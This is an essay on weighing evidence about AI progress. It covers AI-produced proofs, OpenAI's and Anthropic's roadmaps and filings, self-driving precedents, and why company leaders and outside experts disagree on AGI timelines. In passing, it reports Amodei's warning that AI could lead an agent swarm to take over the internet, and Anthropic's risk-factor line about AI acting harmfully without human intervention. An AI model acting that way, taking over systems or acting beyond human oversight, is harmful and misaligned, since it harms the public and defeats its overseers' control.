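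For some work, an occasional success is enough. The weak system in the earlier example fails 90% of the time, but if a computer can easily check its answers, running it 20 times gives at least one correct answer 88% of the time. A product could then keep only the correct answers, even though the same selection makes a demonstration video misleading. This works for proofs and some software, but not for surgery, where failed attempts can't be discarded. It also requires the attempts to be fairly independent, and Astra's 172 failures suggest that repeating an attempt often doesn't help.

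Definitions of general AI differ in how much reliability they need:

| Definition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| HLMI | Reliable success at every task, at lower cost than human workers |
| OpenAI's charter | Reliable success at most economically valuable work |
| LEAP's AGI question | Reliable professional work, at no more than five times the human cost |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's old profit test | Enough reliability for customers to pay |
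| *A Definition of AGI* | High scores across tests of ten mental abilities |
| Chen and colleagues' highest tier | A revolutionary discovery, which could happen once |

A single feat such as the Riemann proof may be enough for Chen and colleagues' highest tier, but it is very weak evidence that HLMI exists, because HLMI also covers routine work that people get right nearly every time.

### When the seller is right

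It is also a mistake to dismiss a result because the company announcing it has something to sell. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* cites a false claim from the previous October as a reason for scrutiny. The earlier claim justified checking the proof, but not assuming that it was wrong.

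This time OpenAI published comments from outside mathematicians, including Bloom, who had rejected the October claim (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem*). Liu reports that nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. Fields Medalist Tim Gowers called the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics" (Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans*, 2026). Anyone who had ignored the announcement because it came from OpenAI would have missed an important change in what AI could do.

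A seller's bias normally pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1, where the announcement provides no evidence either way. It pushes the ratio below 1 only if a company with a better system would probably have announced something else. Once outsiders have verified a proof, the seller's motives are no reason to doubt the theorem.

Sceptics could still reasonably suspect that AI companies were choosing famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that people had for decades named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He adds that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. This is a strong reply, but an attempt announced in advance would have been better evidence, because Anthropic could have kept quiet about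 any number of failures.

### Questions to ask about a demonstration

1. **Who chose the task?** In February 2026 outside mathematicians set ten problems from their own research, and OpenAI ran an internal model on all of them (OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026)). Liu reports that experts judged about five of the solutions correct. OpenAI had no chance to leave out the harder problems.

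2. **How many tries did it take, and how much human help?** Alpöge guided Claude through months of work on the Riemann hypothesis, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to Torres. The Riemann proof is the greater achievement, but the October results are better evidence of what AI can do without an expert.

3. **Was the material new?** The answer may already be in the literature, or the company may own the test. A problem can also be new in name but need only a small change to a known method.

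4. **What did it cost?** The total should include failed attempts and the time that people spent checking. A definition that requires AI to be cheaper than human workers can't be met by a feat at any price.

5. **Can outsiders repeat it?** Anyone can check a Lean proof, but TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) notes that researchers had no access to the model behind the October results. After the August release, Alpöge said that a public Claude model had reproduced about half of the ten results within a day, without internet access (eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*). Alpöge works for a rival, so that claim deserves the same questions.

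6. **Does the released product match?** An unreleased model can be good evidence of what is possible, but its score doesn't belong to a cheaper or differently tuned version that customers receive.

If a company doesn't answer one of these questions, a forecaster can estimate how likely each possible answer is and average over them, as in the example where one try and twenty seemed equally likely. The result will usually be a ratio somewhat above 1.

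## How far a company roadmap counts as a forecast

A company roadmap is good evidence about a date only if the company would have named a later date, or none, if it had been less confident. Most AI roadmaps fail this test, because missing a date does the company little harm and the company often decides afterwards what counts as success. OpenAI's plan to automate AI research is the clearest example. In October 2025 the company gave dates of September 2026 for an "automated research intern" and March 2028 for an automated researcher. On 6 September 2026 it announced that it had the intern, using a definition it doesn't seem to have published beforehand.

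### What a miss costs

"We will have this by 2028" can be a target, a plan, a sales promise, a forecast or a statement that investors can sue over.

| Kind of statement | Example | What a miss costs the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Target | OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 | Some embarrassment |
| Plan | Paying for data centres to run it | Whatever the company spent and can't reuse |
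| Sales promise | A car sold as soon to be self-driving | Refunds, lawsuits and lost customers |
| Sincere forecast | An executive's honest guess at the date of AGI | Reputation, if anybody keeps score |
| Statement under legal liability | A passage in a share prospectus | Damages, if it misled investors when the company made it |

A company can sensibly set a target that it has only a 30% chance of reaching, because staff who narrowly miss an ambitious target may achieve more than staff who reach an easy one. A plan is better evidence of what the company expects because it costs money, but the spending may be useful even if the date slips. When OpenAI presented its research roadmap, it also described commitments of about $1.4 trillion for roughly 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. If OpenAI's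 planned automated researcher arrives in 2031 instead of 2028, the company can still use the chips to serve customers.

A company loses more by breaking a sales promise, but sellers have the strongest reason to exaggerate, because customers pay before they find out whether the promise will be kept. An honest forecast doesn't have this bias, but outsiders can rarely recognise one. An executive who says "I think" in an interview may be reporting a belief or encouraging investors.

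Research on ordinary companies suggests that these incentives matter. *Truth or Consequences* (Bayus, Jain and Rao, 2001) found signs that some software firms deliberately announced products early to keep rivals out of the market. *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2005) found that managers' willingness to distort earnings forecasts depends on how easily investors can detect the distortion. Earnings have an accounting definition, and investors can check them within months. Nobody can audit "intern-level" AI that way, so an AI roadmap leaves more room for exaggeration.

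Company forecasts can also be too cautious. Press reports in early 2025 put Anthropic's projection of its 2027 revenue at up to $34.5 billion. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report that puts the company's revenue at $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. At the third quarter's rate of about $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic's 2026 revenue would have passed the top of its projection for all of 2027 in early October.

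### Statements that investors can sue over

Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026. A company that does this must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and buyers can sue if it misleads them about something important. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion. With that much money at stake, the company had a strong reason to sound impressive, but it also risked costly lawsuits if it misled buyers. The SEC doesn't vouch for the filing's accuracy, so that risk is the main check on it.

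US law usually protects companies that publish forecasts. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, private investors can't hold a company that already reports to the SEC liable for a forecast if the company labels it as one and adds meaningful warnings. Even without warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false or misleading. The statute doesn't require companies to update their forecasts.

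Initial public offerings such as Anthropic's don't get this protection. The company can still argue in court that its warnings were clear enough, a defence open to both public and private companies, according to Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024). But the law professor Amanda Rose told the SEC that, because of the exclusion, managers make almost no public projections in these offerings. If so, a prospectus without an AGI date is very weak evidence that the managers don't expect AGI, because their lawyers would probably have removed any date.

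Executives speak more freely outside securities filings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) compares this with the 93 pages of risk factors in the company's S-1 filing. Anthropic warns there, without giving a date, that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

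Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the S-1, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic has made computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, so a mistaken plan would be expensive. But fear of rivals could be enough to explain the plan, as it could the spending on data centres.

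#### How Anthropic worded its threshold

One passage in Anthropic's safety policy comes close to being a forecast. It sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which requires the company to "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in a single year. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that automation must also plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend must be likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

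Anthropic published three versions of its statement about this threshold in about two weeks. On 26 October it wrote, "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." On 2 November it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it disclosed "a determination that we have met this threshold", which it said was based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. This is compatible with the determination, which was about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model.

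Anthropic had fixed the definition in advance. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, four months before the determination. But the company didn't disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Its redactions also prevented METR from describing forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't check the expectation.

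Legal liability makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the determination, but it also encourages companies to include warnings. Shareholders who lose money can sue over a risk the company failed to mention, but they have little reason to sue over one that never materialised. The determination appears in a passage warning that Anthropic may recognise an acceleration only after it has happened, so a careful lawyer might recommend including it even if the managers were only moderately confident. But meeting the threshold brings work under the policy, such as recording critical development activity and using AI to watch for insider threats, which Anthropic wouldn't want to take on without good reason. The passage is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic's managers expect research to speed up a great deal, but much weaker evidence about general AI, which the threshold doesn't mention.

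### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's leaders expressed different levels of confidence in the roadmap they presented in October 2025. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said "we think it is plausible" that the company would have an automated research intern by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In a written summary, Altman described both as internal goals and added, "We may totally fail at this goal". The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had made a "very specific prediction" that OpenAI expected to reach both levels by those dates. "Expected" suggests a probability above 50%, while "plausible" might mean 20%, so readers can't derive a single probability from these statements.

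#### Was the definition public?

OpenAI used the "intern" label publicly in 2025 but apparently published no test for it. According to The Decoder, Pachocki said the intern should significantly accelerate human research, but he gave no measure or threshold. Altman's summary added only that it would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI's later goal was to build a true automated researcher "and define what that means".

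OpenAI published its definition in September 2026, when it announced success. A research intern has to "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", and some of those tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. Other people had understood the word differently. In March 2026, S5 Labs' *OpenAI's Path to Autonomous AI Researchers* (2026) described an intern that would tackle specific research problems independently and "end-to-end". This was another company's description, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered the bar, but the verdict depends on which reading is right:

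| What the intern must do | Did OpenAI have it by September 2026? |
|---|---|
| Significantly accelerate human research | Probably, though OpenAI didn't measure by how much |
| Carry out well-defined tasks under human direction | Probably |
| Solve research problems independently from start to finish | Not reliably |

#### What OpenAI's numbers measure

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This ratio measures only how long the agents run, though *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as "more than three days of research output" for every day that people work. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) points out that the total includes agents working in parallel and any helpers they start. If a researcher sets four agents on the same bug for an hour and keeps one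 answer, OpenAI counts four hours.

The figure is better evidence of how quickly habits changed. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked, so their running time relative to human work more than tripled within a few months. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too.

Over six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention, which is more relevant to the definition. Human interns also need help, so this is compatible with working "under human direction". But it rules out an intern that can usually be left alone with a day's work, unless the agents had improved a lot by the end of those six months. OpenAI's definition also mentions tasks that take a few days, but its written account gives no success rate for them.

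A simpler test of "intern-level" is whether a manager would choose the AI over a human intern. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information in July that GPT-5.6 would be preferable to a human research intern for most tasks. The test is clear and other research groups could apply it, but this judgment again came from inside OpenAI.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined what would count as reaching it, and measured and judged the results itself. This is a good reason not to treat the announcement as a forecast that came true, but not a reason to dismiss what OpenAI reported. The company published the intervention rate, which makes the intern look less impressive, and warned that overall progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics". Someone who dismissed the roadmap as pure hype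 in 2025 would have underestimated how much research work agents would be doing eleven months later.

### Other dated claims

Scoring a leader's claim fairly requires the original wording, including any "may" or "probably" that the headlines left out.

| Claim | Made | Due | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human | March 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed |
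| Altman: the first AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change companies' output | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Weaker part met, stronger part missed |
| Amodei: AI will be writing 90% of the code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" will emerge | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Open, but unlikely |
| Musk: AI "might" be smarter than any human | January 2026 | End of 2026 | Open, but unlikely |

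AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the first three as missed. The website has settled five forecasts and counts one as a success. It uses AI models to check at least some of its verdicts. Because it selects the "loudest" predictions, its 20% success rate can't be applied to company roadmaps in general.

Altman's claim is the hardest to score. Companies did begin using agents for programming and customer service in 2025, so the "first" agents had arguably joined the workforce, but there was no clear sign that they had materially changed the output of companies in general. Altman said only that this "may" happen, so his statement would not be false if it did not. The Ledger's verdict is therefore too harsh on the sentence he wrote, though it is fair for the bolder version that most people remember.

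Amodei's statement was much more useful because it had a short deadline and a number, but he didn't specify whose code he meant. Most listeners would have taken "the code" to mean everyone's, and on that reading the forecast clearly failed. By October 2025, Amodei was saying that AI wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. If he meant only Anthropic's code, the forecast came true on time or about a month late, by Anthropic's own count.

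#### "Powerful AI"

Anthropic's claim is closer to a forecast of general AI than the other company statements here. In March 2025 it wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. But in the document it submitted to the US government, Anthropic wrote that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". That wording is weaker and extends the window to the end of 2027.

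Redwood Research points out that "we expect" suggests a probability above 50%, while "could" might mean about 25%. The difference affects how much a missed forecast should count against Anthropic. If the company meant 60%, a miss had a 40% chance if that estimate was right and a 65% chance if the true probability of success was only 35%. A miss would therefore be about 1.6 times as likely if the company was overconfident in this way. If the company meant 25%, it already thought a miss was likely.

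Ryan Greenblatt (2025), Redwood Research's chief scientist, called the forecast unlikely and expected it to be proven clearly wrong by mid-2027. The autumn's proofs have since met the Nobel standard in mathematics and probably in theoretical computer science. Nothing comparable has happened in biology or engineering, and METR found that AI still couldn't handle the most important parts of model training on its own. The stricter wording of the forecast leaves about four months, and Anthropic will probably miss that deadline, though by less than most people would have guessed in 2025.

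#### A date that keeps moving

Between March 2024 and January 2026, Musk's date for AI smarter than any human moved from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. The date slipped by 12 months over 22 months, so it was still getting closer. A forecaster should give almost no weight to a date that slips by a year every year, because it never arrives, but one that slips by about six months a year could still be useful after correcting for the delay. However, two statements are too few to establish a rate, and Musk also weakened "probably" to "might", which makes the newer claim harder to score.

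### What happened to self-driving roadmaps

Self-driving cars are the best precedent, because large companies named exact dates for a difficult AI capability and enough time has passed to see the results.

| Company and promise | Planned wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, early 2018: a driverless taxi service that year | Under 1 year | About 2½ years |
| General Motors, November 2017: driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | About 2 years | About 4½ years to paid driverless rides in one city |
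| Tesla, April 2019: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Under 2 years | About 6 years to a small service with safety monitors in the cars |
| Ford, August 2016: cars without steering wheels in taxi services by 2021 | About 5 years | Never; Ford abandoned the project in 2022 |

Waymo's first launch is the closest parallel to OpenAI's intern. The company opened a taxi service in December 2018, within the promised year, but with safety drivers behind the wheel. It could say that it had launched, even though it hadn't delivered the most important part of the promise, which was driverless operation. The service opened to the public without drivers in October 2020.

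All four roadmaps were wrong about the date. Ford and General Motors gave up, but Waymo now carries paying passengers without drivers in several cities, so sceptics who took the delays as proof that driverless taxis would never work were also wrong. A missed roadmap is therefore some evidence for a later date and very little evidence against eventual arrival, as long as others are still trying.

Automated AI research may face shorter delays than self-driving cars have. A self-driving car has to handle rare situations almost perfectly, and regulators have to approve it, before a company can remove the driver. An AI company can use a research agent that often fails, because most failures waste only time and computing power, and it needs no licence to use one internally. But "automated researcher" is a much less clearly defined goal than driving a car, which makes it easier for a company to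 declare success on time and harder for outsiders to check.

### Turning a date into a probability

For example, a forecaster assessing OpenAI's remaining date, March 2028, should first write down what would count as meeting it, before OpenAI does. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes an AI that can handle entire research projects on its own. Kahn describes an easier standard, an AI that would set its own questions and need "less human input or supervision". The forecaster could require a system that chooses its own questions, completes projects lasting months without human help, and gets results that outside experts rate as highly as those of OpenAI's typical researcher. Such a system would still be well short of a superhuman AI researcher.

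#### The speaker's record

The company's earlier roadmaps come next. In a simple model with invented numbers, a reliable company meets 80% of its dates on a fixed definition and an unreliable one meets 20%. If the forecaster starts with a 25% chance that OpenAI is reliable, the chance of success by March 2028 is

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%

If independent judges had confirmed the intern using a definition published in 2025, the chance that OpenAI is reliable would have risen from 25% to 57%, and the chance of success by March 2028 to 54%. But OpenAI graded itself. Suppose a reliable company would announce success 95% of the time, and an unreliable one, free to choose its definition late, would do so 70% of the time. Then the chance that OpenAI is reliable rises only to 31%, and the chance of success by March 2028 to 39%. Under these assumptions, self-grading removes about four-fifths of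 the increase in both.

#### Allowing for delay

The forecaster shouldn't assign all of the remaining 61% to "never". OpenAI gave itself 29 months from October 2025 to build the automated researcher. A wait one and a half times as long would end around May 2029, and one twice as long around August 2030. General Motors and Waymo both took more than twice as long as planned. If the forecaster assigns half of that 61% to arrival within double the planned time, the chance rises from 39% by March 2028 to about 70% by August 2030. The last 30% covers longer delays and failure.

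#### What a less confident speaker would have said

These figures suit someone who knows only the roadmap. A forecaster who has already studied time horizons and METR's work should start from that evidence, then ask whether OpenAI would have named the same date if it had been less confident. It probably would have, because Altman called the date a goal and said that OpenAI might totally fail, which he could comfortably have said at 30% confidence or at 80%. If there was a 90% chance of OpenAI naming March 2028 when it was on course and a 70% chance when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3, and someone who starts at 40% should move to 46%.

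A firmer statement would deserve more weight. Suppose OpenAI had published a test, given outside judges access and promised customers a refund if it failed. The chance of it naming the date might then have been 60% if it was on course and 15% if it was not. That ratio of 4 would move the same forecaster from 40% to 73%. Companies seldom make promises like that about general AI, so their roadmaps should usually move a forecast by only a few percentage points.

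A roadmap can also be a reason to expect a later date, and a forecaster who adjusts towards bold company dates should be willing to adjust towards cautious ones too. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, before the March 2028 date OpenAI has set for a system that may be weaker. OpenAI knows more than they do about its unreleased models, yet in September 2026 it repeated its date instead of bringing it forward. This is only weak evidence for a later date, because a company may leave a target alone until it is sure of beating it, and an earlier date might have alarmed governments in a month when Pachocki was calling for voluntary slowdowns.

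## Why AI companies and outsiders differ in confidence

The heads of several leading AI companies expect general AI about twenty years sooner than most outside experts do. The two groups differ much less over whether it will come at all, since the typical expert on LEAP's panel gives it an 80% chance this century. Different definitions explain little of the gap. The most likely main cause is that people who expect general AI soon choose to work on it, and companies' knowledge of unreleased models probably adds a few years to the gap. Commercial interest seems to affect what leaders say in public more than what their staff believe, though the evidence about staff is limited.

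### The groups side by side

In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be better than almost everyone at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) summarises such claims as human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, was more cautious, and in August 2025 gave a range of five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035.

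That range is close to the forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In 2020 their median estimate was fifty years away. The February 2026 dates were two years later than those forecast a year earlier, but they predate the models and proofs of autumn 2026.

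| Group | Date of forecast | What counts as general AI | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of most leading AI companies | 2025 | Varies, often undefined | 2026 to 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | Four tests, including robotics | 50% by 2033 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Better than most professionals at non-physical work | 50% by 2047, if it arrives by 2100 |
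| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Same as above | 50% by 2050, if it arrives by 2100 |
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | Late 2023 | HLMI | 50% by 2047 |

The AI Futures Project sells no AI, yet its dates are as early as those of company leaders, so the table doesn't divide neatly into AI providers and everyone else. People who spend most of their time thinking about AGI tend to expect it sooner than other people do, whether or not they sell AI. The table omits investors because they rarely give a date, and one can't be inferred from bond and share prices.

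*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to asking company staff and outsiders the same question. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents divided 100% probability among three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

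The table shows the range covering the middle half of each group's answers. Karger and colleagues combine company employees and policy researchers into one group.

| Group | Chance of slow progress | Chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 17% to 60% | 7% to 20% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 17% to 60% | 5% to 20% |
| Superforecasters | 30% to 66% | 5% to 15% |
| Public | 20% to 60% | 5% to 25% |

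Two economists chosen at random would usually disagree more than the typical economist and the typical AI specialist do. Even among the specialists, most gave the rapid scenario, the one closest to company leaders' predictions, at most a 20% chance.

The public expected faster AI progress than superforecasters did on one question and slower progress on another. On average, the public gave the rapid scenario an 18% chance, compared with 14% among economists and 13% among superforecasters. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked in spring 2026 when AI would succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks, the public's median answer was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

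### Who is on the LEAP panel

LEAP, a three-year series of monthly surveys that began in June 2025, is the best regular source of outside opinion. The panel started with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The Institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys and had to explain their answers in writing, so their opinions are more considered than those most polls collect.

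Murphy and colleagues found no systematic split between the industry members and the academics. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance. This seems to contradict the common belief that people in the AI industry are more optimistic than academics.

However, only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If each of those 20 had a two-in-three chance of giving an earlier date than a randomly chosen academic, and the other 56 were no different from academics, an industry member would give the earlier date about 54% of the time. A comparison of two groups of 76 would usually miss a difference that small. LEAP is good evidence that the industry as a whole doesn't have unusual views, but weak evidence about the few companies that build the most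 advanced models.

The company staff who answered both surveys may also be unrepresentative of their colleagues. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 of them (3%) completed a survey that took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. An engineer who expects AI to transform the world within two years may be less willing than a skeptical colleague to spend a working day on a questionnaire.

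#### A question about other people's answers

The Institute asked LEAP's experts, "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each of three scenarios. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. The white paper and the Institute's announcement presented these predicted vote shares as probabilities, and LEAP's most quoted early result was that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030.

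Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared this to an election. A candidate who is forecast to get 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning rather than a 55% chance.

A predicted share is compatible with very different beliefs. Suppose that an expert answers 23% and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid. If the expert also thinks that 5% of the panel would choose it by mistake after slower progress, the expert's own probability of rapid progress is *p* in

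0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.23

which gives 21%. If the expert thinks that 20% would choose it by mistake, the same answer implies a probability of just 4%.

All this assumes that the experts calculated and reported an average. Some may have given the share they thought most likely, and others may have misread the question, but nobody can now tell who did which. The blogger titotal notes in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and that one superforecaster admitted to misreading it.

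The Institute corrected the wording by early December 2025, about three weeks after releasing the paper. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, who leads the project, defended asking about the panel, saying it lets the Institute score forecasters even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. But titotal suggests a better solution, which is to ask people for both their own probability and a prediction about the panel.

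Bouchard also complained that the "slow" scenario was so advanced that it could push people towards expecting fast progress. One of the white paper's authors replied that some respondents thought AI had already reached that level. By late 2026 AI had probably passed the software part of the scenario, though not the part about household robots.

Karger and colleagues still relied on outside judgement in their later survey, because they asked which scenario a panel of experts would pick, but they asked for probabilities, so nobody had to predict a vote share. The finding that outside experts expect slower progress than company leaders doesn't depend on the flawed question, because answers to LEAP's separate question about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of it by 2039.

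### Testing the explanations

#### Different definitions

Differing definitions don't explain the gap, because people who use similar definitions still give different dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half the entrants in an AI forecasting contest expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The researchers surveyed for ESPAI, who answered a question with nearly the same definition, gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2047.

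Amodei's definition doesn't support this explanation either. AI that is better than almost all humans at almost all things is at least as hard to build as AI that meets LEAP's definition, which leaves out physical work. A stricter definition should give a later date, but Amodei's forecast was more than twenty years earlier than LEAP's.

Definitions matter more when people argue about consequences. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the typical economist expected the economy to grow 3.5% a year in the late 2040s if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, while the typical AI specialist expected 5.3%. They find that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they have different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they differ on how fast AI will improve. Some public arguments that seem to be about when AGI will arrive are probably about its effects.

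#### Knowledge of unreleased models

AI companies see their own models months before anyone else. If that explains their confidence, outsiders should move towards the companies' view when they get access to the models, whether before or at public release.

METR's staff found a speed-up at Anthropic that they hadn't expected, and ESPAI respondents forecast a much earlier date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. If company leaders know more than outsiders, their recent forecasts should also have been more accurate, and Todd rates them as only slightly too optimistic.

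But a lead of a few months can explain only part of a gap of twenty years. Suppose an insider knows that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months while an outsider still believes they double every seven. The insider expects AI to manage year-long software tasks in autumn 2028 and the outsider in mid-2030, a difference of less than two years. Their forecasts of AGI can differ by more if the insider also believes that AI will keep speeding up its own development, but outsiders can read the arguments for that too, and most haven't been persuaded.

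#### Believers join

People who expect AGI soon have more reason than others to spend their careers building it. Suppose that 20% of AI researchers expect it within ten years, and that they are four times as likely as the rest to join an AGI company. Half of the company's researchers will then hold that view, even if none of them has secret information or is exaggerating. An outsider would be mistaken to treat their confidence as new evidence, because differences in who chose to join could have produced it on their own.

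If this explanation is right, people with a strong interest in AI should give early dates even if they have nothing to sell, and the evidence fits well. 80,000 Hours compares two groups of superforecasters who answered the same Metaculus question. One group, recruited without regard to interest in AI, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. The other, Samotsvety, had followed AI closely and gave about 28% by 2030. The release of ChatGPT explains part of the gap, because the first group answered in 2022 and the second in 2023. Samotsvety's own dates moved much earlier between those years.

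Many of the people who now run AI companies also believed in AI before it made them wealthy. In the 1990s, researchers who wanted to build general AI risked ridicule. Amodei writes that he joined the field in 2014, years before Anthropic existed, because recent progress had convinced him that AI would be the best way to speed up medical research.

Because of self-selection, the number of believers inside a company is poor evidence of whether they are right. They could still be right, and they may have joined early because they understood the technology better than their colleagues did.

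#### Money and careers

*The Economist* suggested that marketing may partly explain some of the boldest claims about AI, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). If money drives the claims, we would expect companies that need outside investors to make the boldest ones, leaders to be more cautious where exaggeration could get them sued, and people to lower their estimates after leaving the industry.

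Company leaders roughly fit the first prediction. Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI have all depended on investors, and their heads gave earlier dates than Hassabis, whose company's parent makes vast profits from advertising. Amazon, the largest spender of 2026, has told investors about cloud revenue rather than superintelligence. Meta is an exception, because it can pay for much of its AI from advertising, yet Mark Zuckerberg claimed that superintelligence was "in sight", as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight* reports. The pattern also fits self-selection, since people who start a company to build AGI probably believe in it more than people who run a shopping business.

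The second prediction also holds, since executives have given dates more freely in interviews than in documents that investors can sue over. Private knowledge can't explain this difference, because the same people are speaking in both, but their lawyers' caution may be the only reason for it.

Daniel Kokotajlo kept his early dates for general AI after leaving OpenAI, which doesn't fit the idea that pay explains insiders' confidence. He now leads some of the best-known independent forecasts and has since moved his dates in both directions as new results came in, as an honest forecaster would. Ilya Sutskever also left OpenAI, but he still has a stake because his new company, Safe Superintelligence, is trying to build advanced AI. Two famous people are a tiny sample, and those who leave because they have lost faith in AGI may never write about it. Former employees also lose only the salary,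 keeping the same beliefs, many of the same friends and often a reputation for having predicted rapid progress.

Self-interest can also lead a company to understate AI's progress. Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI had sped up its research was lower than METR's. A higher figure would have been more impressive to investors, but it could also have brought new obligations under Anthropic's own safety policy.

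#### Shared circles

Many people who forecast AGI know one another, read the same essays and move between the same organisations. If these ties shape their forecasts, groups that look separate but share members will change their minds together.

The field is small, and its groups share people and funders. Eli Lifland was one of the leaders of Samotsvety and is also an author of the AI Futures Project's forecasts, so treating the two groups as independent would count him twice. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had turned down a job at the company. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, helped fund both LEAP's white paper and Karger and colleagues' survey, though this doesn't seem to have pushed the results towards the companies' dates.

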